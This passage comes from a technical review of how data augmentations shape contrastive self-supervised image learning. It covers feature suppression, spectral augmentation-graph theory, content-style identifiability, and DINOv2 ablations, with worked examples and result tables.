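| SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 39.9 |
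| SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | 98.7 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
| Untrained network | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

SimCLR learned small digits well when both digits were small, but stopped learning them once a larger digit was available for matching. Random crops often miss a small digit, but that can't be the main cause of this failure.

The third experiment added extra channels to each image, filled with random bits that were the same in both views. A few bits were enough to ruin the features. Ten bits give 1,024 combinations, so in a batch of 1,024 photographs, each shares its code with about one other. With 20 bits, the chance that a photograph shares its code with any other in the batch is about one in a thousand, and the network can match views almost perfectly using only the bits. Each further bit doubles the number of codes, so the batch would also have to double to keep the task equally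 hard. The bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, because it can't reconstruct the picture from the bits alone.

Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that many of these images are unrealistic and that they mainly tested methods that use negatives. In a preliminary test, BYOL, which does not use negatives, showed the same problem with random bits. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) found similar suppression in SimCLR and MoCo v2, also on artificial images. Both networks captured colour and texture well but did worse on shape.

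Longer training won't necessarily help, because a network can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring a feature completely. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved this for an idealised case. They say that a network suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. With an unlimited number of negatives, and leaving out constants, the contrastive loss becomes

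$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^{+})\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{f(x^{+})^{\top} f(x^{-})/\tau}$$

where f(x) and f(x⁺) are the outputs for two views of one photograph and f(x⁻) is the output for another. The first term is lowest when the two views get the same output. The second is lowest when the outputs for all photographs spread evenly over a sphere. Now suppose the colour of a photograph is itself a point drawn evenly from such a sphere, and so is its shape. A network that outputs only the colour minimises both terms, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Real features aren't distributed so neatly, and the proof doesn't say which solution training will find. But it does establish that the loss alone can't be relied on to prevent suppression.

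To see which features training picks up, Robinson and colleagues made images in which colour, shape and texture each took one of ten values. Across 33 SimCLR networks with different settings, those with a lower loss were better at colour and worse at shape and texture. Networks trained at a high temperature learned colour well but shape and texture poorly, while those trained at a low temperature did the opposite. A low temperature puts more weight on negatives that closely resemble the photograph. If those negatives have the same colour as the photograph, the network can't use colour to distinguish them, so it has to use other features and begins to represent colour less well.

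Their remedy, implicit feature modification, subtracts a small amount ε from the similarity of the positive pair, adds it to the similarity of every negative, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. For example, with a positive pair at similarity 0.9, three negatives at 0.1 and a temperature of 0.2, the ordinary loss is 0.05. Setting ε to 0.1 changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises the loss to 0.14, so the network can still reduce its loss after the easy feature has separated the images. On the artificial images, this improved the network's encoding of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gain on ordinary photographs was small, from 80.4% to at most 81.1% for MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes.

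### Destroying information on purpose

*Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) argues that common practice doesn't fit a common explanation of augmentations, which is that they should change only what later tasks don't need. Some theories formalise this explanation by dividing an image into content and style. Bird identification, for example, needs colour, yet the standard recipe alters hue. Researchers could make a network ignore colour by converting every picture to greyscale, but they don't, because colour is useful. Full invariance to brightness changes would make every class look the same to the network, since enough of these changes turn any picture completely black or white.

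Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentations work by making each feature unreliable. If colour is sometimes missing or wrong, the network has to learn other features too, but colour is still intact often enough to be worth learning.

They tested this with a viewmaker, a second network that learns to alter images to make matching as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. The images were small photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a shape, digit or letter laid on top. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits and draw extra squares around the shapes, which often made them unreadable. Even so, the features were usually better for classifying both the photographs and the overlays than those learned with SimCLR's standard augmentations.

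| Images | Photograph: viewmaker / standard (%) | Overlay: viewmaker / standard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 84.5 / 86.2 | – |
| Shape | 79.8 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Digit | 69.3 / 58.8 | 94.3 / 86.7 |
| Letter | 71.9 / 74.8 | 96.9 / 94.1 |

The viewmaker helps mostly when two features compete, although the letters are an exception for the photograph task. The first row rules out the possibility that it is simply better at everything. It also leaves much of the problem unsolved, since accuracy on the photographs still drops from 84.5% to 69.3% when digits appear.

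A simplified mathematical model supports the same account. In it, each feature k has strength u in one view and v in the other, related by

$$v = \alpha_k u + \sqrt{1-\alpha_k^2}\;\xi$$

where ξ is random noise. At α_k = 1 the augmentation preserves the feature exactly, and at 0 it destroys it. Tamkin and colleagues show that learning one feature quickly can slow the learning of others, and that adding noise to the easiest feature can speed the others up. The model is linear, so it shows that the mechanism is possible without showing how much it contributes in a deep network.

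The objection is strongest against the idea of complete invariance, which few networks reach. MoCo trained with added rotation, for instance, still classified orientation with accuracy well above the 25% expected from guessing. Feature dropout explains why a damaging augmentation can help overall, but it doesn't remove the harm that Xiao and colleagues measured, because a feature that is unreliable in training may still end up poorly represented.

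### Different classes and different kinds of image

An average score can hide these losses. In *No Free Lunch in Self Supervised Representation Learning*, Bendidi, Bardes and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks, gradually varying the strength or probability of one augmentation at a time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on individual classes did, sometimes in opposite directions. With VICReg, a method that doesn't use negatives, small crops improved accuracy on caterpillars, which the network can recognise by texture, and reduced it on crocodiles.

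Their count of conflicting classes is less convincing. They call two classes opposed if any of three correlation measures is below −0.3 and statistically significant at the 5% level, and they count every class with at least one opponent. They find more such classes in CIFAR-100 than in CIFAR-10 and attribute this to classes that overlap when colours change. But a class in CIFAR-100 has 99 possible opponents and a class in CIFAR-10 has only nine, so chance alone would produce a difference in the same direction.

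Plant identification is a natural test of whether colour changes do harm. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Plant Image Representations*, Moummad, Zaher and colleagues (2026) trained SimCLR on 213,550 photographs of 4,271 species and identified new photographs by their nearest neighbours in feature space. All runs used crops and flips.

| Added augmentations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.70 |
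| Colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation | 9.70 |
| Colour jitter, greyscale, blur | 9.96 |
| Colour jitter, posterisation, affine changes | 10.35 |
| The same, plus greyscale | 9.83 |
| The same, plus blur | 8.76 |

Posterisation reduces the number of colour levels, and affine changes rotate, shift, scale or slant the picture. Blur lowered the score most, which makes sense if species differ in fine details such as leaf veins. Greyscale and solarisation lowered it by half a point or less, which is too little to support firm conclusions. Every good recipe includes colour jitter, even though colour helps to identify plants. This suggests that blocking the histogram shortcut is worth losing some colour information, but Moummad and colleagues didn't test their best recipe without jitter.

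They describe the best result as nearly matching an upper bound of 10.61%, which came from a network trained with species labels. But that network was trained with only crops and flips, so more augmentations might have improved it. They achieved much larger gains by training a bigger model on about 1.1 million plant photographs. Given one labelled example per species, it identified 77.4% of pictures in a test set, compared with 35.6% for the same design trained on ImageNet. The training photographs probably account for most of that gain, although the augmentations differed too.

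Whether colour distortion helps can also depend on how the features are tested. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to pictures of the aurora and found that colour distortion somewhat improved classification but made the features worse for clustering, so the final version left it out.

Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, added augmentations one at a time while training on microscope images of embryos. They used SwAV, a method that trains the network to assign both views of an image to the same cluster. Linear-probe accuracy was 72.1% with crops alone and 85.7% with eight augmentations, including rotation, brightness changes, sharpening and blur. With eight more, mostly distortions and noise, it was 82.7%.

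They conclude that the number of augmentations matters more than which ones are used. The experiment can't establish this, because they added the augmentations in one fixed order and trained each combination once. Sharpening alone added almost five points, while the flip added nothing. With 781 test images, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

Their most useful finding is about the two microscopes that produced the embryo images. None of the augmentations hid which microscope an image came from, and a two-dimensional map of the features showed the images grouped mainly by microscope and only then by the embryos' condition. Both views of an embryo always come from the same microscope, so the microscope is an easy cue for matching them, much like the digits that Chen, Luo and Li added to photographs. The features still captured the biology, since the conditions remained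 reasonably distinct within the images from each microscope.

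## When matching two views recovers the right categories

Two views of a dog photo usually share the lawn and the lighting as well as the dog, and a network can lower the contrastive loss by using any of them. Yet training often produces features that sort photographs by the objects in them. Theorists have tried to explain this using the amount of information the two views share, the properties an augmentation leaves unchanged, and how often different photographs produce the same view. All these explanations work best when both crops show the same kind of object, so they work less well for cluttered scenes, where two crops can show different objects.

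### Sharing only what the task needs

Mutual information, written I(a; b), measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, use it to define the best views for a given task. If x is a photograph, y its label, and v₁ and v₂ its two views, the best views minimise

$$I(v_1; v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1; y) = I(v_2; y) = I(x; y)$$

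Each view has to keep all the photograph's information about the label, and the two views should share as little else as possible. The proof assumes an ideal network that keeps all the information one view contains about the other and discards the rest.

Suppose every photograph shows either a chair or a table, equally often. The label then carries one bit of information, and ideal views share exactly that bit. If both views also show which of eight equally common types of room the furniture is in, they share four bits, three of which are irrelevant to the label. The extra bits can make classifiers later trained on the network's features generalise worse. If the crops often miss the furniture, the views share too little information about the label, and the network loses information that the task needs.

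So accuracy should first rise and then fall as the two views share less information. Tian and colleagues tested this by cutting pairs of small patches from large photographs and varying the distance between them. Among offsets from 64 to 384 pixels, linear-probe accuracy on two other image sets was highest at 128. On ImageNet, accuracy also peaked at a moderate strength of colour jitter, and at a minimum crop area of 20% of the image, the value MoCo v2 uses.

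But the amount of shared information doesn't determine which information the network learns. Tian and colleagues showed this themselves with videos of digits moving over a background photograph. One view was a series of frames, and the other was a later frame that they altered so that only chosen factors matched. There were ten classes of digits and ten of backgrounds, so guessing either one gives an error of about 90%.

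| Shared by the two views | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 |
| Digit and background | 88.2 | 53.9 |

In the last row, the views still share the digit, but the network hardly learns it. The proof assumes an ideal network, which would have kept both factors. Real networks don't meet that assumption, so two views can share the right information without the network learning much of it.

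The principle also requires knowing the task in advance. Tian and colleagues trained a second network to recolour images so that the views shared as little information as possible. Without labels, this network usually removed too much information, and results varied from run to run. When they added 5,000 labelled images to preserve information about the labels, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.0% for ordinary RGB images. Using labels is useful in practice, but it gives up the aim of learning without them.

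### Content that survives every augmentation

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, start from the hidden variables that produce an image. They divide these into content c, which augmentation never changes, and style s, which it may change. An image and its augmented copy are then

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

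The main assumptions are these:

- The function f is smooth and invertible, so an image fully determines its hidden variables.
- The hidden variables are continuous, and nearly every combination of values can occur.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, though not necessarily every time.

Content and style don't have to be independent. A hare's colour, for example, may depend on its being a hare.

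The network g produces as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H(g(x))$$

where H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. With many negatives, the ordinary contrastive loss approximates this one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth network at the minimum satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. Its output therefore contains all of the content and depends on nothing else. The first term is zero only if changes in style leave the output alone, and the outputs can fill the whole space only if the network uses every content variable.

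This result is called block identification because the model recovers the content as a block without separating the individual variables. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes the same limit for contrastive learning across two kinds of data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an earlier proof that contrastive training can recover the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection, but that proof assumes a more specific process for generating the data.

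Block identification requires one output per content variable. Robinson and colleagues proved that a network can minimise the loss while ignoring shape or colour completely, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because they allowed the network too few outputs to hold every shared feature. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, networks with too few outputs learned a mixture of some of the content, and those with too many also encoded some style.

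Style can remain predictable from the learned features even when the network has the right number of outputs. With five content and five style variables, the features explained at least 98% of the variation in content in every simulation. They explained 7% of the variation in style when the variables were independent and all of the style changed between views, but 80% when style depended on content. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) found that half-trained networks still encoded a little style information in two of three runs, and that further contrastive training removed it.

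Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained SimCLR-style networks on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. They measured how accurately a classifier could name the object and how much of the variation in background hue the features explained.

| Augmentation | Object accuracy | Background hue explained |
|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
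| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The kind of object never changes between views, so it should count as content in every row. But with small crops alone, the network learned the background colour perfectly and identified objects no better than chance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts and to real augmentations breaking the assumptions. For instance, distorting the colours can produce images that the original process never would.

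Images with many objects pose a more basic problem, because the augmentation determines what counts as content. If one crop shows a couch and the other a refrigerator, the kind of object has changed and so counts as style, while the type of room counts as content. A crop of the couch also reveals nothing about the refrigerator, so f is no longer invertible. And the theoretical model treats a property as style whether it changes in one pair out of a hundred or in half of them. Two crops of a real image often, but not always, show the same kind of object, and a useful theory has to cover that case.

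### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, handle partial agreement by treating all possible views as points in a graph. The weight of the edge between views x and x′ is the probability that a random photograph produces them as its two views:

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[A(x \mid \bar{x})\,A(x' \mid \bar{x})\right]$$

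Here A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmenting photograph x̄ gives view x. Adding up the weights at x gives w_x, the probability that a random view is x. The normalised matrix of the graph has the entries

$$\bar{A}_{xx'} = \frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}}$$

HaoChen and colleagues replace the usual contrastive loss with the spectral contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

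where x and x⁺ come from the same photograph and x and x⁻ are independent random views. The first term rewards similar outputs for a positive pair, and the second penalises outputs for random pairs that aren't at right angles.

The connection between the graph and the loss takes three steps:

1. Give each view a list of k numbers, u_x, and choose the lists so that the products u_xᵀu_x′ come as close as possible to the entries of the matrix, measured by squared error.
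2. Write u_x as √w_x f(x) and expand the square. Each pair of views then contributes a constant, the term −2w_xx′ f(x)ᵀf(x′), and the term w_x w_x′ (f(x)ᵀf(x′))².
3. Add these up over all pairs. The weights w_xx′ turn the middle terms into an average over positive pairs, and the products w_x w_x′ turn the last terms into an average over independent pairs. Apart from the constant, the total is the spectral loss.

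Minimising the loss therefore means finding the best approximation to the matrix with k numbers per view. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation uses the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. After a simple rescaling, each eigenvector assigns a number to every view. The average of the numbers assigned to a view's possible partners equals the view's own number times the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is close to 1, two views of one photograph nearly always have similar numbers. The leading eigenvectors are the properties on which views of the same photograph agree most reliably, and a network with few outputs learns these first. The network may learn mixtures of the eigenvectors, but a linear classifier can undo the mixing.

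Most methods don't use the spectral loss, although HaoChen and colleagues report that it matches or beats several standard methods on linear probes. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) analyses the standard loss more directly. If a network's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the batch is infinitely large, the standard loss equals, up to a constant, a simpler loss whose spreading term depends only on the covariances of the outputs. Training with the simpler loss gave almost identical results.

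For a network that minimises the spectral loss, HaoChen and colleagues bound the linear-probe error by a multiple of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity α is the error of the best possible guess at a photograph's label from a single view. To find ρ, divide the graph into k/2 groups, look at the group with the largest share of its edge weight leading outside, and choose the division that makes this share as small as possible. A large ρ means that the graph has no more than k/2 natural clusters. The theorem also requires k to be at least twice the number of classes.

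HaoChen and colleagues expect α to be tiny on ImageNet, because a crop of a husky will almost never be identical to a crop of a Birman cat. This is plausible for object-centred images, but many crops of a kitchen photograph labelled "refrigerator" show something else, so α may be large for images like that.

### Chairs, tables and rooms

A hypothetical example shows how gradually a category can disappear. Suppose every crop shows either a chair or a table, each equally often, and the probability that a photograph's two crops show different kinds of furniture is q. We can treat all chair crops as one point in the graph and all table crops as another.

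Two chair crops then have weight (1 − q)/2, as do two table crops. A chair crop followed by a table crop has weight q/2, as does the reverse. Each point has a total weight of 1/2, so normalising doubles every entry:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-q & q \\ q & 1-q \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvector (1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 and gives every crop the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The eigenvector (1, −1) separates chairs from tables, and its eigenvalue is 1 − 2q.

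Suppose one piece of furniture dominates each photograph and appears in a fraction a of its crops. Since the program draws the two crops independently, q = 2a(1 − a), which can't exceed 0.5. The table gives a for several values of q, and the mutual information between the kinds shown in the two crops.

| Mismatch q | Crops showing the main item | Strength of chair–table feature | Shared information (bits) |
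|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 92% | 0.7 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 72% | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Learning an eigenvector lowers the spectral loss by the square of its eigenvalue. Learning the chair–table feature therefore lowers it by 0.49 at q = 0.15 but by only 0.04 at q = 0.4, even though nearly three-quarters of the crops still show the main item.

If the two crops shared nothing else, the network would learn even this weak feature, because doing so would reduce the loss. But suppose the crops also show one of eight room types, independently of the furniture, and indicate different rooms only 5% of the time. Separating eight rooms takes seven eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue of about 0.94. A network with eight outputs would use one for the constant and seven for the rooms, leaving none for the chair–table distinction even at q = 0.15.

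A ninth output would be enough to include the furniture here, and real networks have many more than nine. But crops of a real photograph also share many more properties, such as lighting, decoration and camera. At q = 0.4, any property with a strength above 0.2 would come before the furniture. Whether a network learns the object therefore depends on how reliably crops agree about it compared with the other properties they share. In real homes the room also predicts the furniture to some extent, so room features would preserve part of the distinction.

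### How different photographs become linked

The example assumes that all chair crops belong together, but a training program doesn't have this information and never directly pairs crops from different photographs. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) explains how photographs of one class could still end up close together. Two cars may look different as a whole but produce nearly the same crop of a tyre. Training pulls the views of each car together, so the similar tyre crops also bring the two cars closer. Cars with no similar crops can still be linked through a chain of other cars, each of which shares a similar crop with the next.

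In their version of the graph, the points are whole photographs, and an edge joins two photographs that can produce an identical view. They assume that the two views of a photograph belong to different classes with probability at most α, which corresponds to q in the furniture example. They also assume that the photographs in each class form a connected graph, with a radius of D steps, and that training brings the two views of each photograph within a distance ε. The classification loss then satisfies

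$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} \leq \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where M is the number of negatives and both losses are adjusted for the number of terms they compare. Long chains and poorly matched views loosen the bound. With the 16,382 negatives of a large SimCLR batch, the last term is only about 0.02.

The mismatch term is much larger. At α = 0.15 it is 1.55, while guessing evenly between two categories gives an ordinary cross-entropy loss of 0.69. The bound then guarantees nothing better than guessing, although in the furniture example the chair–table feature would still have a strength of 0.7. The bound is useful when mismatches are very rare, but it doesn't show how much harm a moderate number would do.

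Zhang and colleagues warn that augmentation can be too weak, leaving photographs isolated because they share no views, or so strong that photographs from different classes also produce the same views and training pulls the classes together. They tested this by varying the crop area on CIFAR-10.

| Crop area | Accuracy (%) | Links between photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Most photographs isolated |
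| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% between classes |

If links were random with respect to class, about 90% would join different classes, so the links in the last row are close to random. But CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels, so a crop of 1% to 3% contains just 10 to 31 pixels and might fail simply because it shows too little to recognise. Zhang and colleagues also couldn't search all possible augmentations for identical views. Instead, they linked two views when they were close in the feature space of a pretrained network, so the graph they measured already depended on that network's measure of similarity.

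### The same loss with useless features

In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) object that views of different photographs may hardly overlap. A network could place all dogs on one side of its output space and all cats on the other. If no two photographs share a view, randomly shuffling the photographs' positions, while keeping each photograph's views together, would not change the loss. Every positive pair would match as well as before, and the positions as a whole would be just as spread out. But after the shuffle, a linear classifier could no longer separate dogs from cats.

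Saunshi and colleagues prove a general version of this for two equally common classes and a network with few outputs compared with the number of images. They show that for any such network, there is another with a loss at least as low but accuracy close to guessing. In graph terms, each photograph forms a separate cluster with an eigenvalue of 1, so the eigenvalues don't distinguish features that separate the classes from those that don't.

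In one example, each input is a list of numbers that are either 1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first few. Augmentation leaves those unchanged and multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This seems to mark the others as unimportant, but their signs survive, so each view still identifies its original input.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
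| Constructed to be good | 4.939 | 100 |
| Constructed to be bad | 4.939 | 50 |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear representation has the highest loss but nearly perfect accuracy. Its accuracy is high because it can't express the complicated shuffled solutions. Even the penalty on large weights raises accuracy by 15 points while barely changing the loss. Both are effects of inductive bias, the tendency of a network design and training procedure to favour some solutions over others.

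To find out whether real views overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class had produced a given view. With the standard SimCLR augmentations, it was right more than 99.5% of the time. Their theory implies that, at an error of 0.5%, all the leading eigenvalues are within about 0.01 of 1 when the contrastive model has few outputs compared with the number of photographs. With eigenvalues this close together, the ordering by strength in the furniture example would mean very little.

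HaoChen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that two photographs in a training set almost never share a view, but their theory concerns the graph of all photographs that could exist, which contains far more near-duplicates, so a test with 5,000 photographs can't show how sparse that larger graph is.

Saunshi and colleagues added a few coded pixels to each CIFAR-10 image so that views of different images could never coincide, however many images there were. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer (a network built from simple fully connected layers) used these pixels to reach a very low contrastive loss, and their accuracy fell close to chance. A ResNet-18 ignored the pixels and learned useful features despite a higher loss, so useful features don't require views of different images to overlap exactly. They also found a slightly modified ResNet that reached a low loss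 with poor accuracy under the standard augmentations, but only by deliberately training it to do so.

The graph is still useful after these findings, but its edges have to depend on how the network responds to the crops. Two tyre crops never match pixel for pixel, so they link two cars only if the network responds to them in nearly the same way. A ResNet that ignores the coded pixels treats many different views as equivalent, which restores the links those pixels were meant to break. Likewise, putting all chair crops at one point in the furniture example assumes a network that already responds to them alike. The augmentations and photographs determine which crops are paired in training, while the network's design affects how far the effect of each pairing spreads. Saunshi and colleagues were able to prove a guarantee that accounts for the network's design, but only for linear representations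 of fixed features.

### What more photographs and more views can fix

Other recent work asks how well a network can learn from a limited sample. Waida and Kanamori (2026), in *Is Spectral Self-Supervised Learning a Minimax Optimal Method of Density Ratio Estimation?*, study the spectral loss as a way to estimate how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance:

$$R(x, x') = \frac{p(x, x')}{p(x)\,p(x')}$$

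If the ratio is smooth and the spectral loss is suitably regularised, the error provably falls with the number of training pairs almost as fast as any method could achieve in the worst case, so the loss wastes little data. The error can fall faster still when the pairs come from augmenting the same photograph and some further conditions hold.

Fleissner, Ghoshdastidar and Kpotufe (2026), in *An Analysis of Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Dependent Samples*, consider many views of each photograph, which aren't independent. Earlier theory mostly avoided this problem by assuming a small, fixed number of views. For simple networks, they prove that their error bound for using all the views together is never worse than the bound for splitting the photographs into groups and using one view of each. With augmentations such as masking, more views can also speed up learning. But enlarging the set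 of augmentations can eventually remove features that a later task needs. For example, if the set masks every pixel in turn, a network that learns to ignore all these changes can't use any of the pixels.

Better estimation can't make up for mismatched pairs. In the furniture example, R is 2(1 − q) for two crops of the same kind and 2q for two of different kinds. At q = 0.15 these are 1.7 and 0.3, a clear difference that a network could estimate better with more photographs. At q = 0.4 they are 1.2 and 0.8. At q = 0.5 both are 1, so training wouldn't favor separating chairs from tables, even with unlimited photographs.

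## Whether large models still need hand-designed augmentations

The theories of content and style assume that augmentations matter because training makes the network ignore whatever they change. SimCLR's results fit that account, but they came from ResNets trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) argues that colour changes and similar alterations help mainly by giving the network more varied images to train on, and that cropping is sufficient with enough photographs.

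### Four versions of DINOv2

DINOv2 combines DINO's matching of crops with a second task, in which the student predicts the teacher's features for hidden patches. Each photograph yields two global crops, covering 32% to 100% of its area, and eight local crops, covering 5% to 32%. Moutakanni and colleagues kept both tasks and changed how the program makes the crops:

- Original is the usual recipe. It alters each crop separately with random colour jitter, greyscale, blur, flips and solarisation.
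- Shared uses the same alterations but applies one random draw of them to every crop of a photograph.
- Crop+Resize uses random resized crops and nothing else.
- Crop also removes the random zooming and stretching. It resizes the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out squares of 224 or 98 pixels.

Under Shared, all ten crops of a photograph get the same tint, so the loss doesn't reward the network for ignoring colour. A photograph of a dog might be tinted blue one time and yellow the next. Over training, the network processes the dog in many colours, but it never has to match a blue dog with a yellow one.

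The difference between Original and Shared estimates how much the network gains from matching views with different colours. The difference between Shared and Crop+Resize estimates how much it gains from seeing more varied images.

Moutakanni and colleagues also measured how much invariance each network had learned. They made 16 augmented views of each of 100 images and averaged the cosine similarity between views of the same image.

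| Setting | Views of one photograph differ in colour | Colours vary during training | Random zoom and shape | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.69 |
| Shared | No | Yes | Yes | 0.64 |
| Crop+Resize | No | No | Yes | 0.58 |
| Crop | No | No | No | 0.56 |

### Results as the data grows

A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet scored 1.3 points lower on the ImageNet linear probe with the Shared augmentations than with the Original ones. The gap shrank to 1.0 point when the model was trained on ImageNet-22k, which has about 14 million photographs, and to 0.4 points on LVD-142M, which has 142 million.

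Earlier methods lost far more when researchers removed every augmentation except random resized crops. SimCLR lost 27.6 points and BYOL lost 13.1. Moutakanni and colleagues compare these losses with DINOv2's small loss under Shared, which still varies the colours. The matching DINOv2 setting is Crop+Resize, which reached 78.7% on ImageNet, while Original scored well above 80%. DINOv2 therefore loses more without colour changes than it does under Shared, but still far less than SimCLR.

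Repetition may explain why the size of the dataset matters. The ImageNet runs took 125,000 steps with 2,048 photographs each, so every photograph was used about 200 times. Without colour changes, training for longer on ImageNet made the features worse, which Moutakanni and colleagues attribute to overfitting, but it kept helping on the two larger collections. Augmentations also gave better results in short runs. The researchers suspect that augmentations make optimisation easier, although they don't know how.

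For LVD-142M, they also trained versions without the hidden patches, so the only task was matching crops. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and on the species in iNaturalist 2018.

| Setting | ImageNet, with hidden patches (%) | ImageNet, without (%) | Species, with (%) | Species, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 84.0 | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Shared | 84.0 | 82.6 | 73.6 | 74.1 |
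| Crop+Resize | 83.5 | 82.6 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Crop | 83.4 | 82.1 | 71.4 | 69.8 |

The species scores with hidden patches are the best support for the paper's argument. Shared does exactly as well as Original, so matching across colours adds nothing, but variety does help, since Crop+Resize scores 2.5 points lower. It is a little odd, though, that extra variety still helps this much with 142 million photographs.

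On ImageNet, hiding patches partly substitutes for augmentation. Without hidden patches, the accuracy gap between Original and Shared grows from 0.4 points to 1.4, and the gap between Original and Crop grows from 1.0 to 1.9. The small drop in accuracy at large scale therefore depends partly on DINOv2's patch-hiding task, which SimCLR and BYOL don't have.

Even so, the Crop network performed well for its time, reaching 84.0% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet-22k. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA as a method without hand-designed augmentations. I-JEPA reached 71.3% with a larger network trained on the same photographs.

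Moutakanni and colleagues also found that unsuitable training settings can make augmentations look essential. They used one set of hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate) for short runs on ImageNet and another for long runs on the larger collections. On ImageNet, Crop+Resize scored 78.7% with the first set and only 49.6% with the second. That 29-point gap is larger than the drop in SimCLR's accuracy when augmentations were removed. Switching only the learning rate raised the score from 49.6% to 74.2%, while no other single change took it above 53.4%. Researchers had tuned the older methods with augmentations, so some of the accuracy lost without augmentations may have been due to settings that no longer suited the task.

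### Traffic signs, logos and X-rays

Researchers had also chosen the usual augmentations largely by their effect on ImageNet. Moutakanni and colleagues therefore tested networks trained on ImageNet-22k on tasks that nobody had used to tune DINOv2. The chest X-ray row gives the average AUROC over four datasets. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

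| Task | Original | Shared | Crop+Resize | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 80.3 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 85.1 |
| Logos | 80.1 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 76.9 |
| Retail products (Products-10k) | 66.5 | 68.1 | 67.7 | 67.3 |
| Fire risk, from the air | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Land use, from the air | 91.9 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Chest X-rays | 77.8 | 79.2 | 78.6 | 78.8 |

Removing random zooming and stretching, the difference between Crop+Resize and Crop, raises accuracy on traffic signs by almost nine points. Signs use colour to carry meaning, but preserving colour doesn't seem enough to explain the rise from 80.3% to 85.1%, because Crop+Resize also leaves the colours alone and has the lowest score on signs. It doesn't flip images either, so mirrored arrows can't be the main problem. On logos, removing the zooming and stretching lowers accuracy by almost four points. Logos appear at many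 sizes in photographs, so the network may benefit from practice with different scales, but Moutakanni and colleagues didn't test this.

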